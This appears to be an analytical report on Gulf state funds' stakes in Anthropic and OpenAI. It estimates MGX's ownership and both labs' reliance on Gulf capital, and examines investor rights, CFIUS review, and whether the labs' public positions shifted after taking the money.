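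There is some evidence that Anthropic can resist outside pressure. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed it to loosen its limits on military uses of Claude and threatened to label the company a security risk. Anthropic refused, even though the American government has far more power over it than any Gulf fund does. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes its reply that "we cannot in good conscience accede". In March, Amodei confirmed that the government had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

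But the Pentagon dispute was public, and refusing also won Anthropic admirers. An investor would probably make a smaller request in private, and customers would never know if Anthropic agreed to it. Executives may also find it easier to defy a threat like the Pentagon's than to turn down several billion dollars from a friendly shareholder. The episode makes the plan more credible than it looked in 2025, but it does not show that the plan would work in the case Amodei was worried about.

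### The charge of a double standard

Anthropic kept warning about authoritarian AI after it had taken Gulf money. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in an essay in January 2026, the month before MGX joined Anthropic's funding round (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In May, two weeks before MGX invested again, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, said that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

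In June, The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) pointed out that the policy paper did not mention Anthropic's Emirati shareholder, and concluded that the company was as "ethically flexible" as its competitors. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the outlet, "Like China, the UAE is at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance." Tokson broadly agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China, but he thinks its talk of democracy has more to do with avoiding regulation than with conviction, and takes the Emirati stake as evidence.

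The UAE's poor human rights record is not in serious dispute. The US State Department's report for 2024 cites credible accounts of disappearances, arbitrary detention and the pursuit of critics abroad. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, gives the country 18 points out of 100. The Intercept also cites a 2020 investigation by Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a digital surveillance research group at the University of Toronto. Marczak linked Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, to hacking and surveillance operations. People who care mainly about Emirati dissidents object that Anthropic, whatever the size of the stake, gave business and respectability to an official whom researchers connect with spying on those dissidents.

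Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept, so its position has to be inferred from what it and Amodei have written elsewhere. The policy paper says it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because that is the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism". China is also the only country besides the United States with strong labs near the frontier, and it has a vast army and surveillance state. On this view, the UAE may be just as authoritarian, but it is much less dangerous to other countries. The Intercept accepts that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited.

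This is a good reason to worry more about China, but not to leave out the UAE. In the paper, Anthropic says it is concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". It also says it supports limiting the ability of authoritarian regimes to develop and deploy advanced AI. Neither statement makes an exception for American allies. Anthropic could have avoided much of the criticism by naming its Gulf shareholders in the paper and explaining why it thought the risk acceptable, as Amodei had already done for his staff.

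But Tokson's inference about motives goes too far. Amodei told employees in a private message that the money would benefit dictators and that he wished the company were not in this position. A cynic would have had little reason to write that to people who already worked for him. The message reads more like that of someone who held the principle but decided that following it would mean giving up too much.

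### Chinese customers and Emirati shareholders

On 4 September 2025, a day after Bloomberg reported on Qatar's investment, Anthropic tightened its rules on customers. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese firm can no longer get Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore.

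An executive put the effect of the ban on sales to Chinese firms at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" of revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic expected about $4 billion of revenue in 2025, so a loss of $200 million would have been 5% of it. Semafor also reported that no American AI company had limited sales to China before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic does whatever its competitors do.

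On its face, the ban does not contradict the Gulf investment. A Chinese company that uses Claude could pass what it learns to the Chinese army or train a competing model on Claude's answers. Owning shares entitles QIA to part of Anthropic's profits, but does not let it do either of those things. The ban also applies only to majority ownership, and no Gulf fund owns close to half of Anthropic.

Anthropic's explanation for the ban is harder to reconcile with its approach to the UAE. It argued that companies controlled by authoritarian states can be legally ordered to share data or help intelligence services, and that such orders are hard to resist whatever the companies' managers prefer. This is plausible for Chinese companies and at least as plausible for G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Yet the ban does not cover the UAE, and Amodei had said he wanted to sell there.

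The Intercept found internet records suggesting that both G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools, including Claude. The double standard is therefore easier to find among Anthropic's customers than among its shareholders. If G42 uses Claude to write software for hospitals, there may be no harm. If it uses Claude to sort intercepted messages, it would be doing what Anthropic said it feared from Chinese companies. Internet records can't show how G42 uses Claude, so whether its access is harmful depends on whether Anthropic enforces its acceptable use rules, which was one of Amodei's two conditions for doing business in the region.

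## How much do OpenAI and Anthropic depend on Gulf money?

Amodei told employees in July 2025 that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how much any Gulf fund has invested in it, but figures that have come out since then allow rough estimates. Abu Dhabi's MGX probably owns between 1% and 2% of Anthropic, and Anthropic could now easily replace MGX as an investor. OpenAI depends on the Gulf somewhat more, because in late 2026 it was struggling to fill a funding round that UAE investors were reportedly helping to lead.

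### The share sales so far

The table lists the main known sales of OpenAI and Anthropic shares in which investors linked to Gulf states took part or were in talks to take part.

| Lab | Date | Gulf investors | Total sale | Valuation | Gulf amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2024 (FTX's shares) | ATIC | $884 million | About $17 billion, implied | About $500 million |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | QIA | $13 billion | $183 billion | Undisclosed |
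| Anthropic | February 2026 | MGX, as a co-leader | $30 billion | $380 billion | Reportedly "hundreds of millions" |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | MGX and QIA | $65 billion | $965 billion | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | November 2026 (listing) | MGX | $93.5 billion | $1.5 trillion | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | October 2024 | MGX | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | MGX, as a co-leader | $122 billion | $852 billion | Undisclosed |
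| OpenAI | November 2026 | UAE investors, in talks | $11 billion of a planned $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Undisclosed |

MGX's part in the 2026 rounds is from Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, and QIA's return in May is from Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. The listing figure is the 1.127 billion shares in the public offering (Anthropic, 2026) multiplied by $83 each. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold. The table is incomplete for OpenAI, because Varghese describes the March 2026 round as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, so there were four earlier ones after its first investment.

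Only ATIC's purchase has a known price, and it brought Anthropic no cash. Several investors can co-lead a round without supplying most of the money, so the other purchases may not have been very large. MGX's reported share of Anthropic's February round was at most about 3%. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had already committed $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion March round. That left about $12 billion for MGX and the many smaller investors, so MGX supplied less than 10% of the round, and probably much less.

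Anthropic's $65 billion May round also included less than $65 billion in new money, because $15 billion of it was earlier commitments by cloud companies, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

If Gulf funds supplied a tenth of Anthropic's three private rounds in the table, a generous assumption, they would have invested $10.8 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors before its listing, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale alongside it. The Gulf funds' share would be about 4% of the combined $258 billion. MGX's purchase in the listing would add to this, but its size is unknown.

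MGX also joined a $20 billion funding round for Elon Musk's xAI in January 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). xAI has since merged with SpaceX. Because MGX holds stakes in three competing developers, it can invest more in whichever offers the best terms.

### How much of Anthropic does MGX own?

MGX has not published the size of its stake, but a spokesperson gave Bloomberg a figure from which a minimum follows. At the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November, Anthropic's first day of trading, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion. If MGX owns $N$ shares and paid an average of $c$ dollars for each, then

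$$N \times (97.17 - c) = \$20\text{ billion}.$$

The number of shares is smallest if MGX paid nothing for them, so it must own at least $20 billion ÷ $97.17, or about 206 million shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, which implies roughly 18.1 billion shares in all. MGX's stake is therefore at least

$$\frac{206\text{ million}}{18.1\text{ billion}} \approx 1.1\%.$$

This assumes that the spokesperson's figure covers only shares MGX still holds, and that the $1.5 trillion counts every share. A second price gives almost the same share count. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic ended the week worth $1.6 trillion, and Zinner gives that day's closing price as $88.91, which implies 18 billion shares. The prospectus is less useful on MGX itself, because American rules require a company to name only its directors,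 its senior executives and shareholders who own more than 5% of a class of voting shares.

MGX paid for its shares, so its true stake is larger. Investors in the February round paid the equivalent of roughly $25 a share, based on the valuation then and adjusted for the shares Anthropic has sold since. If that was MGX's average price, it owns about 277 million shares, or 1.5% of the company. An average close to May's price, roughly $58, would put the stake at 2.8%, but MGX would then have spent nearly $30 billion. That is hard to believe, because its whole AI fund is $49 billion and has backed 14 companies. A large purchase in the listing could raise the stake without adding much to the gain. The stake is still most likely between 1% and 2%.

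The February price also fits poorly with the other reports. At $25 a share, MGX would have paid about $6.9 billion for its stake, many times the "hundreds of millions" that Bloomberg reported. Even $900 million invested in February would have gained only about $2.6 billion by November. Much of the $20 billion must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely shares MGX bought earlier at lower prices. Varghese confirms that MGX already held some shares before February.

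Part of MGX's gain may come from the Anthropic shares that ATIC bought in the FTX sale. Those shares could have grown to about $14 billion, and ATIC and MGX both have links to Mubadala. If MGX now counts the shares as its own, they account for about two-thirds of its gain. This is a guess, because no public document shows such a transfer. If it is right, most of MGX's gain comes from $500 million that went to FTX's creditors, and Anthropic received much less Gulf money than the value of MGX's stake suggests.

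Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, before a slight dilution from the extra shares the underwriters bought. At $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $219 billion and $201 billion. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon also holds notes it can convert into shares at about $2 or $5 each, and that converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%.

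MGX's stake is closer in size to those of Anthropic's larger financial investors. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, two American venture capital firms, each have a stake worth about $25 billion, or 1.6% of the company at the end of its first week. Hedgeweek's *Coatue poised for multibillion-dollar gain from $10.5bn Anthropic stake* puts the stake of Coatue, an American investment firm, at $10.5 billion.

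Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing and sell Claude, which no Gulf fund does. Customers who bought through cloud companies' marketplaces accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*. The filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Anthropic's customers would notice nothing if QIA and MGX sold all their shares, but Anthropic would be in serious trouble within days if Amazon and Google stopped supplying computing and selling Claude.

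### What could sales to the UAE bring in?

OpenAI has not published its revenue from the UAE, but a hypothetical sale gives a sense of scale. Selling ChatGPT Plus for every resident at list price would bring in about $2.6 billion a year, or 7.5% of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026. The same $2.6 billion would be about 5% of its annualised revenue, which had grown by 77% in a year to $50 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

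Nobody has agreed to such a sale, and the calculation includes babies, existing subscribers and people who would never use the app. If one resident in ten had a subscription, the revenue would be $264 million, less than 1% of the year's total.

The $2.6 billion ceiling covers only Plus subscriptions. Ministries, banks and oil companies might spend far more on AI agents than on chatbots for their staff. But the UAE would have to spend $5 billion a year, or about $455 per resident, to provide a tenth of OpenAI's current annualised revenue. That is nearly twice what Plus would cost for the entire population, and OpenAI's sales elsewhere are growing quickly too.

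Money will also flow from OpenAI to the Gulf. If OpenAI rents the whole first phase of Stargate UAE, it could owe its Emirati partners about $2 billion a year, on the hypothetical terms used earlier. To cover that rent from sales in the UAE, it would need nearly as much revenue as the hypothetical national subscription would bring in.

Anthropic has not published its sales in the Gulf. It has no announced deal there on the scale of OpenAI's, so it almost certainly depends on the region for capital rather than revenue.

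### Would other investors have filled the gap?

How much the labs depend on Gulf money is determined by whether other investors would have supplied it, so the Gulf share of their funding can overstate or understate that dependence. The best evidence is what other investors were doing when the Gulf funds invested.

In late 2026, Anthropic had plenty of potential buyers besides Gulf investors. Pereira, citing Bloomberg, reports in *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer* that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. The offering was then worth up to $64.4 billion, so orders totaled roughly $450 billion. Real demand was lower, because large investors often order more shares of a popular listing than they want, expecting the banks to cut their orders.

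But Anthropic then tested that demand. It raised the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million, priced them at $83, above its published range of $70 to $78, and sold another 147 million to the underwriters. The market was weak at the time, with the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies down about 7% over three months. If MGX had not bought its shares, another investor would have, probably at the same price.

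Anthropic also raised $26 billion in the private sale to seven companies from outside the Gulf: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's investment arm. Zinner found that $12.5 billion of it, from Google and AMD, replaced financing they had already promised. Five of the seven also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so they can expect some of their money back as orders. Both facts slightly weaken the sale as evidence that Anthropic can raise money without the Gulf.

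The $117 billion from the share sales leaves Anthropic with little need for Gulf money in the near future. Together with its liquidity at the end of September 2026, that comes to about $264 billion, more than three and a half times the roughly $70.7 billion in computing and other commitments due over the following twelve months. Anthropic will probably have to raise more eventually because its total commitments are far larger, but it can choose when to do so.

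Capital was much scarcer when Amodei made his case in July 2025. Anthropic's latest round, four months earlier, had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and some professional investors thought the price too high. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Notable Capital, an American venture firm, baffled its own backers by putting about 10% of the American part of its fund into that round. Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model, R1.

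The whole market was also smaller in 2025. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly double the amount for all of 2025, according to Ya Libnan. That puts the 2025 total at a little over $208 billion. Amodei thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest in AI, which would have been nearly half of that total. This comparison overstates the region's share, because Gulf funds would have spread the money over several years and many companies. Still, a lab that ruled out the region in 2025 was giving up a much larger part of the available capital than it would have been a year later.

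Losing the Qatar Investment Authority's (QIA) money would probably have left Anthropic with only a small gap to fill. Anthropic's valuation tripled between March and September 2025, which suggests that investors were easy to find. If QIA had supplied a tenth of the September round, Anthropic would have had to raise another $1.3 billion from investors who had already accepted the higher valuation.

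Large suppliers later committed much more than that. Fortune (2026) lists investment commitments of up to $40 billion from Google, $10 billion from Nvidia and $5 billion from Microsoft. A lab that turns down Gulf funds may therefore become more dependent on the companies that sell it chips and cloud computing. Someone who worries mainly about authoritarian governments may readily accept that dependence.

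Some of the money MGX invests could be replaced, because much of it comes from outside investors. If MGX did not exist, a pension fund that wanted to own part of a frontier lab could invest through Coatue or another manager. The labs would therefore lose less than the full amount MGX invests, though Abu Dhabi's own contribution might be harder to replace.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. In early October 2026 it was discussing a $30 billion round with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*). Later that month it cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, with UAE investors and Coatue leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). On 6 November investors sent OpenAI $11 billion, and Deutscher wrote that up to $9 billion more might follow. Bloomberg's sources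 did not name the investors, so it is unclear whether any of this money came from the Gulf. A month later OpenAI was still looking for the rest.

Investors ordered far more Anthropic shares than were available, while OpenAI could not quickly sell even $20 billion of shares at the price it wanted. If the UAE investors had withdrawn, OpenAI might have had to raise less or accept a lower price. It might have lost more than the UAE's own investment, because a lead investor's withdrawal can also scare off others who were relying on its judgement.

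OpenAI could have afforded a lower valuation, though it would have been embarrassing. To raise $20 billion, it would have had to sell 2% of itself at a valuation of $1 trillion, compared with 1.6% at $1.25 trillion. It could also have managed with a smaller round, because it already had plenty of cash and the missing $9 billion would cover less than two and a half months of spending at the rate it expects for 2026. One of Dina's sources called the round "opportunistic", a bridge to a stock market listing, which is believable given how much cash OpenAI had.

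OpenAI's need for outside money grows after 2026. In July, it projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion through 2030. Subtracting the $45 billion it expects to use up in 2026 leaves about $233 billion for the following four years. OpenAI has roughly $130 billion in hand, so it would have to raise another $100 billion or so. It plans to list in 2027, and a listing as successful as Anthropic's would raise that much at once, from thousands of investors. If the listing is delayed or goes badly, OpenAI will have to go back to the few investors who can commit several billion dollars at a time, several of which are in the Gulf.

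## What power does a state shareholder have over a lab's decisions?

A government that owns shares in a lab can influence it through legal rights, or because the lab wants more of the government's money. MGX and QIA appear to have very few legal rights at either Anthropic or OpenAI. Informal influence is harder to rule out, because neither side would have to write anything down.

### Votes and board seats at Anthropic

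Investors in a private company usually negotiate for some mix of votes, board seats, private information and vetoes over major decisions. Until Anthropic listed, holders of its voting preferred shares together elected one of its seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That director was Yasmin Razavi of the American venture firm Spark Capital. Under an earlier version of the company's charter, certain decisions needed approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board. Any further rights were in an investors' agreement that Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. MGX and QIA may have received private financial reports, as large investors in start-ups often do, but the right to those reports normally ends when a company lists.

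The November listing left investors with even less formal power. Seven co-founders now own, through their own company, a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Class A shares, the kind Anthropic sold to the public, carry the other 49.9%. Their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026).

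MGX bought Class A shares in the listing and presumably holds its older shares in the same form. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold non-voting Class N shares. If nobody else holds many of those, about 12.2 billion of Anthropic's 18.1 billion shares are Class A. A stake of 277 million shares, or 1.5% of the company, would then carry

$$\frac{277\text{ million}}{12.2\text{ billion}} \times 49.9\% \approx 1.1\%$$

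of the general vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which would roughly double MGX's weight to 2.3%. The same would happen if the founders' share lapsed, as it does once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days.

No outside investor normally chooses a director either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, has the right to elect a majority of the board. The founders decide the other seats through their share. The trustees choose their own successors, and now include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model.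 This might matter if the company wanted to put Claude's weights in a Gulf data centre.

The trust's weaknesses do not help foreign investors much. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree, and he considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. It protects Anthropic against shareholders who want to take control, but not against executives who want to please them. For example, if a manager cut a paragraph about the UAE from a policy paper, the trustees would probably never hear about it.

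MGX has one legal right that many small shareholders lack. Delaware law lets investors who hold at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's other duties, and MGX's stake is worth about ten thousand times that. MGX could argue in court that Anthropic had neglected shareholders' financial interests, but it would probably lose, because the law protects informed directors with no personal interest in a decision unless the decision was wildly unreasonable.

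### How the OpenAI Foundation limits investors

OpenAI has published less about its investors' rights. Its *Built to benefit everyone* states that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company in which investors hold shares. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but it is not the only body that can remove them. Other shareholders may therefore be able to help remove a director but not choose the replacement. Even Microsoft, whose 27% stake was valued at $135 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, cannot appoint a director.

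The Foundation can also stop the release of a new model. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* traces this veto to OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Those agreements give OpenAI's safeguards an outside enforcer, which Anthropic's trust does not obviously have. But when the restructuring took effect, the Foundation and the company had nearly the same directors, including Sam Altman. The directors who could veto a risky release were also responsible for a company that needed billions from investors.

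MGX has no publicly known seat on either board. OpenAI has not published its agreements with MGX, so MGX may have information rights or a say over later share sales. A veto over model releases would not help much with the kinds of influence a Gulf state is most likely to want, because it does not cover where OpenAI builds data centres or what Altman says about human rights.

### When a fund must notify the US government

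The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury secretary chairs, can review foreign investments for national security risks and impose conditions on them. The president can block a deal or order an investor to sell. The committee has always been able to review deals that give a foreign investor control of an American business. A stake of up to 10% does not count as control if the investor holds it only as a passive investment.

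Congress extended the committee's reach in 2018 to some smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier lab probably falls into at least one of these groups. A minority stake in such a business comes within the committee's reach if it gives the investor any of the following:

- access to technical information that is not public
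- a board seat, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to one
- a part in important decisions about the technology or data, other than by voting shares

Most notifications are voluntary, but a state investor must notify the committee if it gets 25% or more of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the investor. A separate rule requires notification from investors who gain control of a company, or one of the listed rights in it, if sending them its technology would require an export licence. The investor must file at least 30 days before the deal closes, and the fine for failing to do so can equal the value of the deal.

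Suppose QIA, which the Qatari state owns outright, bought 1% of Anthropic on the stock market. It would spend about $15 billion and get no board seat, no private information and no role in decisions. QIA would not have to notify anyone, and the committee could not review the purchase.

If QIA paid $30 million for 30% of the votes in a start-up that designs advanced AI chips, it would have to notify the committee, although the deal would be one five-hundredth the size. In a comparable case, Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Altman had also backed.

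The 25% rule will rarely apply to the largest labs. To get a quarter of the votes at Anthropic, QIA would need just over half of the Class A shares. At the offering price, these would cost about $507 billion, nearly all of the $524 billion that QIA managed in September 2025. The committee could review a much smaller purchase that came with an observer's seat, but QIA would have to report the purchase only if the rule on export licences applied.

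Government ownership makes the committee more suspicious of an investor, but it does not let the committee review a passive stake. In February 2025, President Trump's *America First Investment Policy* welcomed passive investment from all foreigners and promised faster reviews to investors from allied countries that kept their distance from America's adversaries. The committee keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has examined MGX's or QIA's holdings.

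### Influence without rights

The committee looks at the rights an investor acquires, so it would miss the influence an investor gains when an executive hopes for more investment. Amodei told employees in July 2025 that he expected Gulf investors to gain this kind of soft power. MGX then bought Anthropic shares in February, May and November 2026. According to Varghese, an MGX spokesperson said that investing over several rounds had kept its average price attractive. The repeated investments also gave Anthropic reason to stay on good terms with MGX for most of the year.

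But Anthropic had many other investors. GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund, lists six co-leaders of the May round, itself included, and 18 other significant investors, including MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor. One investor among 24 has little leverage unless the others might withdraw with it. MGX may have more leverage at OpenAI, where UAE investors were reportedly leading a round that was hard to fill.

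A state can also tie contracts to its investment. In France, MGX is developing up to three gigawatts of data centres with the AI company Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance, and Mistral gets priority access to the computing capacity, according to Varghese. A lab with such an arrangement could lose that capacity as well as capital if it offended its shareholder. OpenAI is close to this position in Abu Dhabi, where it signed its November 2026 agreements while Gulf funds were discussing its next funding round. The timing alone does not show that one depended on the other, but negotiators would probably have had both in mind.

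Executives also have personal reasons to avoid quarrels with investors. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, so a $1 fall in the share price reduces each founder's wealth on paper by about $240 million. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the motive, though a founder may also care about the size of the gift. An executive can most easily avoid a quarrel by saying nothing about an investor's government, and would lose almost nothing by staying silent.

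### Research on sovereign wealth funds as shareholders

Economists have studied how sovereign wealth funds affect the companies they buy into, mostly by looking at share prices. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared 1,018 purchases by such funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors. When a purchase became public, the company's share price rose by more than the market would explain, on average by roughly 1% for the sovereign funds and roughly 5% for the private investors.

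Investors welcomed sovereign funds' money, but less than private money. The "discount" is the difference between the two reactions. Companies that sovereign funds bought into had falling returns on assets and slower sales growth over the next three years. The discount was larger when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under tight government control bought a bigger stake. Bortolotti and his colleagues concluded that political influence makes companies less valuable.

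Other researchers found less interference. *Friends or Foes?* (Kotter and Lel, 2011) examined 417 investments by sovereign funds. Share prices rose by about 2% around the announcement, but the funds had no substantial effect on the companies' long-run performance or governance. *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) studied 227 purchases and 47 sales, and found that just over half of the companies later experienced at least one event that suggested monitoring or influence by the fund.

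These results conflict less than they seem to, because a fund can steer some business towards a company without changing its profits enough to be statistically detectable. Another explanation for the discount is that private buyers often push managers to raise profits, and passive funds don't. The missing four percentage points would then be due more to the lack of that pressure than to interference by the fund. The result on board seats favours Bortolotti and his colleagues' explanation, though a fund may also ask for a seat when it already expects trouble.

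Board seats and large stakes are associated with a bigger discount. MGX has a small stake in Anthropic and no known board seat, so this evidence suggests it should do little harm to the company's finances. None of the three studies tested whether companies became quieter about a shareholder's human rights record, which they could do without losing profit.

### Uber and its Saudi investor

In June 2016, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund bought $3.5 billion of new Uber shares at a valuation of $62.5 billion. This gave it 5.6% of the company, probably a larger percentage than MGX owns of Anthropic. The fund's head, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, joined Uber's board, so a Saudi official could take part in the company's decisions. No Gulf official is known to do so at Anthropic or OpenAI.

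After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate in October 2018, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, withdrew from a large investment conference that the fund was hosting in Riyadh that month. The fund had a director on Uber's board but either could not prevent his withdrawal or did not try.

A year later, Axios asked Khosrowshahi about the murder and Al-Rumayyan's place on the board. He called the killing a serious mistake and compared it to Uber's own mistakes with self-driving cars, one of which had killed a pedestrian. He expressed regret to Axios soon after the interview, and after a public outcry he said he did not believe what he had said.

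Nobody has produced evidence that the Saudi fund asked Khosrowshahi to defend it, and the remark did not help the fund. He may just have answered clumsily. But he would have had much less reason to make an excuse if the country involved had owned no Uber shares. The episode is the clearest public example of how a state shareholder might affect what an executive says without giving an instruction, and it became visible only because an interviewer asked a direct question on camera.

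MGX has less legal power over Anthropic than the Saudi investor had over Uber, since its stake is smaller and it has no board seat. The comparison is less reassuring about informal influence. When Khosrowshahi spoke, Uber had already received the Saudi money and, as a listed company, could raise capital elsewhere. A lab that still needs its Gulf investors has more reason to avoid offending them.

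### What the labs said before and after

If Gulf money changed the labs' public positions, their statements should differ before and after they took it. MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and QIA first invested in Anthropic in September 2025. The table excludes Abu Dhabi's purchase of FTX's Anthropic shares, because that money went to FTX's creditors.

| Lab and subject | Before the investment | After the investment |
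|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Gulf data centres | Amodei tells staff it should not build any (July 2025) | Amodei warns that undemocratic host governments could seize data centres (January 2026) |
| Anthropic on chip exports | Supports limits that cover the Gulf (April 2025) | Supports limits on authoritarian regimes, with China as the focus (May 2026) |
| Anthropic on human rights | Warns that autocrats could use AI to abuse their people (2024) | Repeats the warning without mentioning its Emirati shareholder (May 2026) |
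| OpenAI on Gulf data centres | Altman seeks Emirati money for chip factories (early 2024) | Announces Stargate UAE (May 2025) |
| OpenAI on chip exports | Altman asks for clear rules on which chips may go abroad (July 2024) | Plans a campus that depends on licensed exports to the UAE (May 2025) |
| OpenAI on human rights | Altman warns that authoritarian governments will use AI to spy on citizens (July 2024) | Calls the UAE deal "rooted in democratic values" (May 2025) |

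Anthropic's positions changed little. In *Securing America's Compute Advantage* (2025), it supported a Biden administration rule that limited chip exports to most countries, including the UAE and Qatar. It wanted to tighten part of the rule, but also to let countries with secure data centres buy more chips under agreements between governments. The Trump administration dropped the rule the following month, so Anthropic may have later focused on China because the policy debate in Washington had changed.

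The best evidence that Anthropic kept its independence is a warning Amodei published four months after QIA invested and weeks before MGX co-led a round. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that undemocratic governments whose countries host large data centres for foreign companies might seize the machines and use the AI running on them, though he considered this a smaller danger than China. He named no Gulf state, but the description fits Abu Dhabi better than almost anywhere else.

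By contrast, the omission of the Gulf monarchies from Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper suggests that a state shareholder can have influence. The Intercept wrote that Anthropic seldom acknowledged publicly that Abu Dhabi owned part of it. But Amodei's 2024 essay, written before Anthropic had accepted any of the Gulf monarchies' money, did not single them out either. Anthropic may have been protecting its investor in 2026, or it may have been writing about authoritarianism as it always had.

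OpenAI's words on human rights changed more. In *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*, Altman (2024) described a choice between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one, and warned that authoritarian governments would make companies hand over their users' data. Ten months later, OpenAI counted the UAE, a monarchy without political parties, among the partners in democratic AI. But Altman was already seeking Emirati money when he wrote the 2024 piece, so MGX's investment can hardly have created his willingness to work with Abu Dhabi, and he had probably never meant his warning to cover the UAE.

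### Safety decisions that cost revenue

Shareholders of any nationality might press a lab to put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic has made several costly safety decisions since it took Gulf money. In April 2026, two months after MGX co-led a funding round, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Varghese reports that MGX invested again the following month and said the money would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research".

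Anthropic then announced a training delay on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10% from the third quarter's level, six weeks without it would cost

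$$\$17\text{ billion} \times \frac{6}{13} \times 10\% \approx \$785\text{ million}.$$

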